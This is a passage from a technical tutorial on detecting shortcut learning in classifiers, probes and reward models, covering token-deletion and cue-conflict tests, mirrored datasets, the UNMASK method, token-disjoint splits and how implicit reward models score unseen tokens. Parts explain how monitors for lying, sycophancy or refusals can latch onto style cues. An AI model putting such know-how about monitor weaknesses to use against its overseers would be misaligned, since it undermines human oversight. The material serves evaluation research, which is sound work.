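The restricted version works only if at least one group contains both labels. If every text with "sorry" is a refusal and no other text is, shuffling within the groups changes nothing, and the gap is zero regardless of what the probe has learned.

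### Deleting or swapping the token

The tests so far concern the dataset or a newly trained control classifier. An intervention keeps the finished classifier fixed and changes its input:

1. Collect texts that contain the token and record the classifier's score on each.
2. Delete the token, or swap it for another word that fits.
3. Check that the intended label still holds.
4. Record the new scores and average the changes.
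5. Repeat with a comparison edit, such as deleting another word of similar frequency.

If the score changes much more than it does under the comparison edit, it depends on the token. Step 3 determines whether that dependence is a fault. For a reward model, interpreting the size of the change also requires a reference, such as the typical score gap between chosen and rejected responses or the share of pairs whose ranking flips.

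An unchanged score after a token is removed is harder to interpret, because texts often contain several cues for the same label. A detector that responds to either "sorry" or "can't" may score "I'm sorry, but I can't help" the same after the apology is removed. Adding the token to texts that lack the labeled property can reveal this dependence. If adding "Sorry for the mix-up" to a helpful answer raises its refusal score, the detector responds to "sorry".

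A cue-conflict test uses texts in which the token points to one label and the property to the other. On a balanced set, an accuracy near 100% means the classifier follows the property when it conflicts with this token. An accuracy near zero means it follows the token, or something that accompanies it. An accuracy of about 50% could mean that it follows a mixture of the two, or that it fails on this kind of text. The test set should therefore also contain texts of the same style in which the token and the property agree.

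### Mirroring the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give a striking example. Their dataset contains short arguments, each with a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. One of their examples is:

- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- Reason: People can choose not to use Google.
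- Correct warrant: Other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- Wrong warrant: All other search engines redirect to Google.

BERT's best run chose the right warrant 77% of the time, only three points below the average for untrained people. This was suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge about the world that the dataset doesn't provide.

Niven and Kao looked for words in the warrants that predict the answer. For each word, they computed its coverage, the share of items in which it appears in only one of the warrants, and its productivity, the share of those items in which that warrant is the correct one. In the training data, "not" had a coverage of 66% and a productivity of 65%. Someone who picks the warrant with "not" and otherwise guesses would get

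0.66 × 0.65 + 0.34 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60

of the training items right. In the test set, the coverage was 77% but the productivity only 52%, so the same rule would get about 51.5%. "Not" was therefore the strongest single cue, but cannot by itself explain BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found other predictive words and phrases, including "is", "do" and "will not".

They then trained BERT on part of the input. With the warrants alone, its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised this to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add the two gains to the 71% and conclude that cues account for all of BERT's performance. This argument is suggestive at most. The figures are the best of repeated runs, and adding the reason lowered the median from 67.5% to 57.4%. Models trained on different inputs may also rely on different cues.

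The mirrored test set is much better evidence. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, when the negated claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant becomes the one saying that all other search engines redirect to Google. A classifier that uses only the warrants makes the same choice for both versions of an item, so it gets exactly one right. This holds for any combination of words in the warrants, even ones nobody has identified. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored set, and its best run reached 53%.

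Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their result supports the narrower conclusion that BERT's choices did not depend on the claim as they should. A model that connected reasons and warrants sensibly but missed the negation in the claim would also score 50%. The test also can't identify which words led to BERT's original score of 77%.

### Spanish code against English prose

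A 2026 experiment used cue conflicts to find out which features classifiers prefer. The researchers took two features with two values each, such as language (Spanish or English) and type of text (code or prose), and wrote passages for all four combinations. They trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose. In this training data, language and type of text predict the label equally well. The test used the other two combinations:

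| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

The classifiers labelled Spanish prose X and English code Y, as expected if they had learned to distinguish the languages. Classifiers that had learned to recognise code would have swapped these labels.

The researchers repeated this with 37 features and 663 pairs of features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using three methods:

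- **Fine-tuning** trained the whole language model to answer X or Y after reading the passage and a question about its category.
- **A mean-pooled probe** read the average of the hidden states over all tokens in the passage.
- **A decision-token probe** read only the hidden state at the end of the question, where the model is about to answer.

The margin between two features was measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and averaged over the two test combinations. Each feature has a strength, like a chess rating, and the margin is roughly the difference between the two strengths. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 96% for probing.

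Language (Spanish versus English) and leetspeak (spelling with digits for letters) were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. If one of these weaker properties coincides with a difference in style in a monitor's training data, the monitor may learn to detect the style instead.

For the mean-pooled probe, a short calculation explains most of the pattern. Suppose that switching one feature moves the average hidden state by a vector a, and switching the other moves it by b. The training classes then differ by a + b, and a strongly regularised linear probe points roughly in that direction. Measured from the midpoint of the training classes, a test passage with the first feature but not the second lies at (a − b)/2. Its score is proportional to

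(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

so the probe follows whichever feature moves the hidden states further. Spanish changes nearly every token in a passage, whereas a single planted word directly changes only one term of the average.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, marks that occur only once, such as a planted random string, counted for much more than their effect on the average hidden state would suggest. The researchers suspect that a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to such a mark wherever it occurs, but they did not establish this. The decision-token probe's results were closer to those of fine-tuning, which makes sense because attention has already gathered information from the passage at that position. On three other language models, the rankings from decision-token probes had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with the fine-tuning ranking, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for mean-pooled probes.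 A test of a mean-pooled probe is therefore a poor guide to what a fine-tuned reward model would learn from the same data.

Instructions that told the classifier to use the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely moved the mean-pooled probe. Making a feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 units of log-odds on average and the probe by 0.2.

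Two of the results show why conflict tests need care. When the features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label, so accuracy near 50% did not reflect a balance between the features. Which feature a model learned also depended on how the features were paired: a model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

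The experiment shows which features classifiers rely on when the training data do not distinguish between them, but real data usually contain some examples that do. The researchers also left most of the execution to AI agents and did not review the code in detail. The person who wrote up the results thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

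### UNMASK

All of these interventions require someone to suspect a particular cue first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues and then tests whether a given classifier uses them.

**Proposing cues.** GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*, *no* or *not*". It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false. Qwen3-32B then checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges near-duplicates. On MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.

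The program validates every pattern on 5,000 training examples, split into a discovery part and a validation part. It measures the association between pattern and label with an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. If a pattern occurs in 40 of 100 chosen responses and 10 of 100 rejected ones, the odds ratio is (40/10)/(60/90) = 6. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in both parts, after correcting for the number of patterns tested. The program also removes patterns that occur in nearly every example with a given label or that predict the label poorly, and then keeps the ten best. Like the z statistic, this stage measures only association.

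The program first looks for natural examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label associated with it. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the program runs a causal test. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without being told what it should be. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

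On MNLI, this confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points, and removing word overlap between the sentences lowered the probability of "entailment" by up to 15 points. Both classifiers learned from the same data, but only BERT used three of the patterns, which shows that a model does not necessarily use every association in its training data.

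Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, which combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the causal test on both models, but removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words did. The result is inconclusive because the test had only 27 usable examples. They estimate its statistical power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time.

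They also applied the first two stages to RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark for reward models. In the Safety subset, they report an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, which occurred only in chosen responses. In their detailed list, however, that figure belongs to a narrower pattern, a refusal phrase in reply to a prompt about personal information, and apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5. In the Math subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with chosen responses, with an odds ratio of 22.7. In the Precise IF subset, which tests following exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant.

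The audit did not include a reward model, so it provides no evidence that any reward model relies on these patterns. Not all of the patterns are shortcuts, either. For example, refusing to disclose someone's personal information may be what makes a response better. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, the empty result for Precise IF could mean either that the subset has no surface cues or that it has cues the proposed patterns could not express.

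### When an edit changes more than the token

Deletion tests have two problems. The deleted word may carry the property, as "not" does in "I'm not happy". Deletion can also leave broken text, and a classifier may react to the damage instead of the missing word.

UNMASK deals with the first problem by rewriting the text and checking the label again. A human reviewer agreed that the label was unchanged in 94 of 100 accepted rewrites. The failures were mostly subtle, such as "never" softened to "rarely". The method also gave sensible results on film reviews, where words such as "excellent" were strongly associated with positive labels. When a rewrite removed these words but kept the review positive, BERT's predictions hardly changed. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited, though this was a single run with one model.

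Its results on toxic comments are less convincing. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Comments are often toxic because they contain an insult, so some of this drop may be correct behaviour. The human reviewer saw only five rewrites for each pattern. The rewrites also removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

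In such cases, it is better to keep the word and change its context, as in the question about making a bath bomb. Niven and Kao's mirrored items avoid the problem in a similar way, since the wording of the warrants is unchanged and most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset.

Removing a word can also damage the text, so the edit should be compared with one that does similar damage. If deleting "sorry" lowers a score by 2 points and deleting other words from the same texts lowers it by 1.8, the word itself explains little of the drop. When a language model rewrites the text to remove the word, it should also produce a rewrite that keeps it. Both versions then have the rewriter's style, so the difference between their scores better estimates the word's effect.

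## Test splits that share no tokens with the training data

Researchers can delete or rewrite only the cues they suspect. A token-disjoint split removes many cues at once, including ones nobody has noticed, because the relevant words in the test data never occur in the training data. A classifier that has only learned which label goes with each word can't use those associations to classify the test data.

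### Hypernyms and the word "animal"

The method comes from hypernym detection, the task of deciding whether one word names a category that includes another. "Animal" is a hypernym of "cat", but "tail" is not. In the mid-2010s, the leading classifiers used word embeddings, which are vectors computed from the contexts where each word appears in a large body of text. A typical classifier took the embeddings of both words, joined end to end, and learned from labelled pairs.

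*Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found that classifiers trained to detect a relation between two words mostly learn a property of one of the words instead. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016) gives the example of a training set that contains (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), all labelled "yes". A classifier can learn from these pairs to accept any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation and proposed preventing it by using training and test sets that share no words.

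The procedure for word pairs is:

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Assign each word at random to the training, validation or test vocabulary.
3. Keep a pair if both of its words belong to the same vocabulary, and put it in the matching set.
4. Discard every pair whose words belong to different vocabularies.

A simplified example uses six pairs and two vocabularies. The training words are "cat", "dog", "animal" and "tail", and the test words are "horse", "rose", "flower" and "thorn".

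| Pair | Is the second word a hypernym of the first? | Where the pair goes |
|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | yes | training |
| dog, tail | no | training |
| horse, animal | yes | discarded |
| dog, flower | no | discarded |
| rose, flower | yes | test |
| rose, thorn | no | test |

A random split could have put (horse, animal) in the test set, where a classifier that accepts every pair ending in "animal" would have got it right. The algorithm discards this pair. Such a classifier rejects both remaining test pairs and gets one right, which is no better than guessing.

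### The cost in data

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan started with 70,679 pairs. Their lexical split kept 28,295 (40%) of them and reduced the training set from 49,475 pairs to 20,335.

Simple arithmetic predicts a loss of about this size. If a share p of the words goes into one vocabulary, about p² of the pairs have both words in it. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan wanted roughly 70% of the kept pairs for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation. To get these proportions, the vocabularies must contain about 54%, 32% and 14% of the words, and the share of pairs that survives is

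0.54² + 0.32² + 0.14² ≈ 0.41

Splitting the words into two equal vocabularies keeps 50% of the pairs. A split that yields nine training pairs for every test pair keeps about 62%, so a researcher can keep more data by accepting a smaller test set. Real datasets deviate from these figures because some words occur in far more pairs than others.

The loss is a serious problem for small datasets. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) provides human ratings of 2,616 concept pairs for how far one concept is a type of the other. It includes a standard random split and a standard lexical split, so other researchers at least don't have to make their own splits and get results that can't be compared.

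Developers use the validation set to choose settings such as the strength of regularisation, so it needs its own vocabulary too. Levy and colleagues took their validation pairs from the training part. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan noticed that the setting that memorises best then scores best on validation pairs with familiar words, although another setting would do better on the test set. The same problem can affect the choice of layer for a probe. If word identity is easiest to read from early layers, as Hewitt and Liang suggested for ELMo, a validation set with familiar words will favour those layers.

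### What has to be disjoint in a sentence

Reward models and most concept probes work on whole texts, and the algorithm for pairs doesn't scale to them. If 80% of the words are training words and a sentence contains 20 different words, the chance that all 20 are training words is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the chance that all are test words is about one in a hundred trillion. A strict split is impossible in practice because nearly every English text of any length contains "the" or "a".

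One compromise is to separate only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). This still discards most of the data. If each sentence has five content words and the vocabulary is split in half, only about 3% of sentences fall entirely within each half. Words such as "not" and "no", which were among the strongest cues in the inference datasets, also remain in both sets. Researchers can avoid discarding data by writing the texts themselves, for example by filling templates from two separate word lists, but the templates then become a shared cue.

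The split that discards the least data separates only the label-bearing tokens. For a refusal probe, the training refusals might use "sorry" and "can't", and the test refusals "unable" and "won't". If each text contains only one such token, no data is discarded. Razin and colleagues used this kind of split when they tested with "certainly" and "nope" in place of "yes" and "no". Its weakness is that someone must list the tokens. The z statistic can help find them, but passing the test shows only that the classifier can do without the listed words. If every refusal in both halves also contains "however", the classifier can still use that word as a cue.

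When the suspected cue is a stock phrase, one can apply the same method to n-grams (sequences of n adjacent tokens). A split on three-token sequences would keep "I'm sorry but" out of the test data but still allow "sorry" on its own.

Different words can share tokens. A tokenizer might divide "happiness" into "happi" and "ness", and "happily" into "happi" and "ly". A split by whole words could then put "happiness" in the training set and "happily" in the test set, even though the classifier has already learned about "happi". A split by token could separate "happy" from "Happy", because many tokenizers give them separate vocabulary entries, even though their vectors are usually similar. A sensible rule is to put all forms of a word on the same side of the split, along with any other words that share a distinctive fragment. Extending this rule to common endings such as "ing" and "s" would put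 most of the vocabulary on one side, because those endings connect so many words.

### Items that come in pairs

Many probe datasets consist of matched pairs, such as a true statement and a false version that differs by one word. The split must keep each pair together.

In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a logistic regression on 852 hidden states to tell original passages from altered ones. The passages came from NQ-Swap, where each question appears once with a passage containing the answer and once with the same passage after the answer has been replaced by a different name or date, so that it contradicts what the language model learned in training. When a random split put the two versions of a question on opposite sides, the training and test data shared tokens, and accuracy on the held-out items at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance. When both versions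 stayed on the same side, it was 0.56.

Yen points out that each separated test item is a near-copy of a training item with the opposite label. A probe that partly memorises the training texts will give the test item its partner's label, which is always wrong. Layer 8 contains little that the probe could use, but someone who saw only the 0.244 might conclude that it represents conflict in reverse.

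Leakage usually raises test accuracy. For example, if a dataset contains five paraphrases of the same harmful request, all with the same label, a random split will spread them across the training and test sets. The remedy is to assign whole groups of related items to one set or the other, instead of assigning items individually. For preference data, a group should include every response to the same prompt.

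A token-disjoint split does not automatically keep paired texts together. Suppose a pair consists of "I'm happy with it" and "I'm bored with it", and the split separates only the emotion words. If "happy" goes to the training vocabulary and "bored" to the test vocabulary, one text ends up in training and the other in test, though they share every other word. Researchers therefore have to assign "happy" and "bored" to the same vocabulary.

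### Familiar words in edge-probing tests

Researchers who study grammar with probes often use edge probing, in which a probe labels a word or phrase, or the relation between two phrases, from their hidden states alone. For years, probes often did about as well on a random encoder, a network with the same design as the language model but random weights, as on the trained model. Many researchers concluded that the probes were learning the tasks by themselves, so they designed more complicated probes.

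In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets to find how many test items a probe could solve by remembering a word or phrase that had only one label in training. They then removed these items and compared BERT with a random encoder on the rest. The table gives four of their results for linear probes.

| Task and dataset | Test items solvable from memory | BERT's accuracy on the rest | Random encoder's accuracy on the rest |
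|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 98% | 82% | 17% |
| Names of people, places and organisations (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 88% | 54% |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 64% | 63% |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 55% | 22% |

On the OntoNotes parts of speech, removing the memorisable items lowered BERT's accuracy by 15% of its original value and the random encoder's by 72%. The random encoder lost more than BERT in 11 of the 17 datasets. This makes sense because random weights still give each word a recognisable vector but contain no learned grammar. The third row is an exception, where a linear probe could not separate the two encoders but a probe with a hidden layer scored 87% on BERT and 80% on the random encoder.

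Ray Choudhury and Kalra suggest that the more complicated probes may not be necessary. Their method also has an advantage over a token-disjoint split, because it removes only test items and keeps all the training data. However, only about 2% of the OntoNotes part-of-speech items survive, and these are unusual because the word is either new or had several labels in training. Some of the drop in accuracy must come from the difficulty of these items, because BERT's accuracy fell too. The surviving items are also not token-disjoint from the training data, so a probe can still guess the most common label for an ambiguous word.

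### What a pass shows

In *Hypernyms under Siege*, Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated the hypernym experiment on four datasets with a lexical split and report that performance "did not decrease dramatically", though they give no figures. Their split discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used about 90% of the rest for training. Levy and colleagues had discarded around half of the pairs and divided the rest equally between training and testing, and Shwartz and colleagues suggest that the resulting small training sets may have caused the large drops Levy and colleagues found.

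If none of the test words appear in the training data, a classifier that passes cannot have done so by memorising a label for each word. A bag-of-words baseline fails such a test by design, because it has no information about words absent from the training data.

A classifier can pass this test without learning the relation between the two words in a pair. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg give an example from one dataset, where "device" occurs in the training data and "appliance" in the test data. Both are typical hypernyms, and their embeddings are similar. A linear classifier that gives "device" a high score will also give a fairly high score to words with similar embeddings. If the learned weight vector points along the embedding of "device", and the embedding of "appliance" has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, then "appliance" gets 80% of the score that "device" gets.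 The classifier has learned which region of the embedding space contains category words, and this works on new words even if it never compares the two words in a pair.

To test this, the researchers recombined words from known hypernym pairs into 139 wrong pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon), and added them to a test set. They measured average precision over the 100 highest-scoring pairs, which is 1 when all of them are real hypernym pairs. The best classifier's average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575, and it accepted 121 of the 139 wrong pairs. Average precision for a similarity measure not trained on labelled pairs rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882.

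This test used a random split, so memorised words may have contributed to the errors. But the classifier would have had trouble with any split. It was a logistic regression on two joined embeddings x and y, so its score was

s(x, y) = w₁·x + w₂·y + b

No term depends on both words together. It follows that

s(rifle, weapon) + s(salmon, animal) = s(rifle, animal) + s(salmon, weapon)

If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, at least one of the wrong pairs must also have a positive score, so no choice of weights gets all four right. A token-disjoint test can't reveal this limitation unless it also contains mixed-up pairs.

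The usual way to check whether similar words could explain a language model probe's result is to train a second probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Both probes should use the same token-disjoint split. If the second probe does as well as the first, similarity between individual words is enough to explain the result. If the first probe reads only the last token, the second should use the average of the input embeddings over all tokens, because a final full stop has the same input embedding in every text.

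If the hidden-state probe does much better than a probe on averaged input embeddings, the layers have added something useful, but it may not be the concept. Averaging discards word order, so the difference could come from phrases such as "not happy".

Changing the vocabulary doesn't change length, format or topic. Puri and Prakash's polite responses would still tend to be longer than the others if no word in the test set occurred in training. If every positive example is a numbered list or is about medicine, that pattern would also remain. Testing a classifier that uses only length on the same split shows how much of the accuracy length alone could explain.

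### Letter counts and control tasks

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split to test whether language models represent how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the two p's in "apple". For a given letter, this count depends entirely on the word. The models' own answers to such questions were close to chance accuracy. For each letter, the researchers sampled words with different counts from Wiktionary and trained linear probes to predict the count. No word occurred in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

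Probes on the last token of each word got more than 80% of the new words right in most layers. In a separate experiment on single tokens, with no token in more than one set, accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where that model has to answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count but fail to use it.

Datta and colleagues did not run a control task, and they were right that they would have learned little from it. When all test words are new, the arbitrary labels a control task assigns them are unrelated to the training labels, so every probe scores at chance. Selectivity then equals accuracy minus a constant, so it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does. They report that Hewitt and Liang themselves accepted splits by word type as an alternative safeguard.

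Memorisation is still possible for words made of several tokens, although Datta and colleagues call it "structurally impossible" because each test word is a new combination of tokens. If a tokenizer divides "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", and "blueberry" into "blue" and "berry", a split by whole words can put one in training and the other in the test set. The probe reads the hidden state at "berry" in both cases, so it could have learned that this token goes with at least two r's. The single-token experiment does not have this problem, and accuracy was highest there, so the main conclusion does not depend on the claim about multi-token words.

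Word length is another possible cue. Words with three e's are longer on average than words with none, and the researchers sampled words by letter count without matching their lengths, so a probe that detects length would do better than chance on new words. Length probably couldn't explain accuracies above 80% for letters across the alphabet, but a length-only baseline would show how much it contributes. Accuracy on single tokens was highest in early layers, so the spelling information may already be in the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before the first layer. A probe on those embeddings would test this.

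### High scores by chance

A test set with many items can still have a small effective size. Yen tested the probe trained on NQ-Swap on 170 claims that a language model had extracted from biographies in which Yen had altered a year. The model had restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, which looks like excellent generalisation.

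Yen then scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions, which are probes with randomly generated weights. At the last layer, the middle 95% had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. The two groups of claims apparently differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction often separates them well. After a correction for testing 21 layers, only the last layer beat the random directions, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them.

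These results come from one researcher and mainly one language model, but the check is easy to run and applies to any test on new words. If random directions often reach an AUROC of 0.9, a probe's score of 0.9 is no evidence that it learned anything transferable from its training data.

### What a failure shows

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan's results show why the drop in score on a token-disjoint split may not equal the amount of memorisation. They compared several methods using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the real hypernym pairs and accepts few other pairs.

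| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on word embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, sentence patterns only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET, sentence patterns and word embeddings | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS, a formula that compares how general two words are | 0.589 | 0.464 |

SLQS is a useful control because it cannot memorise words, such as that "animal" is a right answer. It does not learn from labelled pairs, apart from two settings chosen on the validation set. Yet it lost 0.125, slightly more than the embedding classifier, so the two test sets must differ in difficulty. One likely reason is that SLQS confuses categories with wholes, as in (kibbutz, Israel). Such pairs made up 38% of a sample of its wrong acceptances on the random split and 48% on the lexical split.

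HypeNET, the researchers' own system, learns from the sentences in which both words occur. They attribute its drop to over-generalisation rather than memorisation. On the random split it learned specific patterns, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but on the lexical split it learned only the general "X is Y", which also matches "chocolate is a big problem". That explanation is plausible for the version that uses patterns alone. The version that also receives word embeddings lost 0.201, about twice as much as the pattern-only version, and memorised words may well explain some of the difference.

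The smaller training set also contributes to the gap. A researcher can easily control for this by cutting the random training set to the same size and retraining. Any remaining gap must have another cause.

A probe can also fail on new material when the language model represents the concept and the probe has not used the cue. The argument involves XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose someone trains a truth probe on statements without negation, such as "Paris is in France", and tests it on statements that contain "not". Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it. The product ab then carries the same information as the XOR of the two features. In this example, ab is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed.

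Suppose that the hidden state contains all three quantities along perpendicular vectors:

h = a·u + b·v + ab·w

In the training data b is always +1, so a and ab are identical. The true and false statements differ by 2(u + w), and a simple linear probe will point along u + w. Its score for a statement is then

- a(|u|² + |w|²) for statements without "not"
- a(|u|² − |w|²) for statements with "not"

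If u is longer than w, the probe still ranks the new statements correctly, though by a smaller margin. If the lengths are equal, it performs at chance. If w is longer, it ranks the new statements in reverse order and its AUROC is 0. The model still represents truth linearly in all three cases, and the probe could not have learned anything about the word "not".

Sam Marks raised this problem for arbitrary pairs of features in a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. Probes often transfer to conditions absent from their training data, so the XOR component can't always dominate. Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probe, for example, transferred to six other languages. The argument is strongest when the training and test words differ in a way that is useful for the model to represent, such as negation or language. It is weak for a vocabulary divided at random,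 because representing which half a word is in would be of no use to the model.

One possible remedy is to put "not" in half of the training statements of each class, so that the contributions of w in the formula cancel and the classes differ only by 2u. Training a probe on both conditions and testing it on words absent from the training data is a better test of whether the model represents truth, but it no longer shows how a probe would handle a condition it wasn't trained on.

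### The case for random splits

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan used the random split as their main dataset. They argue that in most applications, one or both words in a new pair will have appeared separately in the training data, so it is useful for a classifier to have learned that "animal" is often a hypernym. In their view, a test with only unfamiliar words measures performance in a rare situation, and they suspect it is too rare to justify the restrictions on training.

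This is a good argument about expected performance, because a refusal detector will often encounter "sorry" after deployment and its developers need to know how well it does on ordinary responses. The argument does not support the claim that the classifier has learned the relation or concept. The mixed-up pairs, such as (rifle, animal), also contain only familiar kinds of words.

The argument for random splits is weakest for reward models, because training a language model against a reward model changes the responses the reward model has to score. Random splits resemble the responses at the start of that training. Later responses may contain words and phrases that were rare or absent in the preference data. How a reward model scores them depends partly on its design, as Razin and colleagues show with a theorem about tokens that never occurred in training.

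## Why two kinds of reward model differ on unseen tokens

Two reward models trained from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss, can still treat unfamiliar words very differently. Several research groups had noticed that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, especially on data unlike their training set. Razin and colleagues trace much of this gap to how each design turns the language model's output into a score.

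### Two formulas for a reward

An explicit reward model is the linear-head design introduced earlier, r(x,y) = u·h(x,y), which reads the hidden state at the end of the response.

An implicit reward model has no added head. It compares the probability that the language model in training, π, gives the response with the probability from a frozen reference model, π_ref:

r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

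The constant β is positive, and Razin and colleagues mostly set it to 0.01. The reference model is normally a copy of the language model from before training, so every response starts with a reward of zero. With that value of β, if training doubles a response's probability, its reward becomes 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models on preference pairs, uses this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Any language model trained with DPO is therefore also an implicit reward model.

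The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To get these, the language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token v in its vocabulary. The logit is U_v·h, where h is the hidden state just before the token being predicted and U_v is a vector that belongs to v alone. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

"Yes" and "certainly" can both be one-word answers to the same question. The explicit model reads the hidden state after each answer and scores it with the same vector u, so if the two states are similar because the words mean similar things, the scores are similar too. The implicit model uses the hidden state before the answer, which is the same for both words, and multiplies it by a different vector for each word. What it learns about the vector for "yes" doesn't automatically carry over to the vector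 for "certainly".

### One step of training

Razin and colleagues derive how one gradient step on a training pair changes the reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They assume hidden states stay fixed, so training changes only u in the explicit model and only the vectors U_v in the implicit one.

In the explicit model, the step adds a small multiple of h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻) to u. The reward of the other response changes by

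Δr = ηg · h(x̄,ȳ)·(h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻))

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong response. If the hidden state of a paraphrase has an inner product of 0.8 with that of the chosen response and 0.3 with that of the rejected one, its reward rises by 0.5ηg. The individual tokens don't appear in this formula. They matter only through their effect on the hidden states, although that effect can be large.

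The formula for the implicit model compares every token of the new response with every token of the chosen one. Each comparison contributes the inner product of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. The rejected response contributes a similar sum with a minus sign, and the total is multiplied by ηgβ². (This is an approximation that holds for small learning rates.)

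Let a be a token in the new response and b a token in the training response. Let P be the language model's probabilities for the next token just before a, and Q its probabilities just before b. Then

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − Q(a) − P(b) + Σ P(v)Q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "yes" and "sure" are interchangeable and that each has a probability of 0.5 in both contexts. The sum is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which gives two possible values:

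- If the tokens match, ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5.
- If they differ, ρ = 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5.

If the chosen answer is "yes" and the two contexts have similar hidden states, the step raises the reward of "yes" and lowers the reward of "sure", because probabilities must add up to 1 and "sure" holds much of the probability that "yes" can gain. In slides about the work, Razin and colleagues describe the implicit model's dynamics for distinct tokens as the opposite of the explicit model's.

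A lower reward does not necessarily mean a lower rank, though. Suppose the rejected answer is "no", and another answer, "never", doesn't occur in training. Both start with negligible probability. For one-word answers to the same prompt, the step raises the logit of "yes" by an amount we can call one unit and lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount. Softmax then subtracts 0.5 units from every log-probability, because half of the probability was on "yes".

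| Answer | Change in logit | Change in reward (in proportion) |
|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | +1 | +0.5 |
| sure (unseen) | 0 | −0.5 |
| no (rejected) | −1 | −1.5 |
| never (unseen) | 0 | −0.5 |

"Sure" and "never" lose exactly the same amount. The model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no", but not which of the two unseen answers agrees with the user.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Theorem 2 in Razin and colleagues' paper turns this tie into a general result. It has three main assumptions:

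- The hidden states stay fixed during training.
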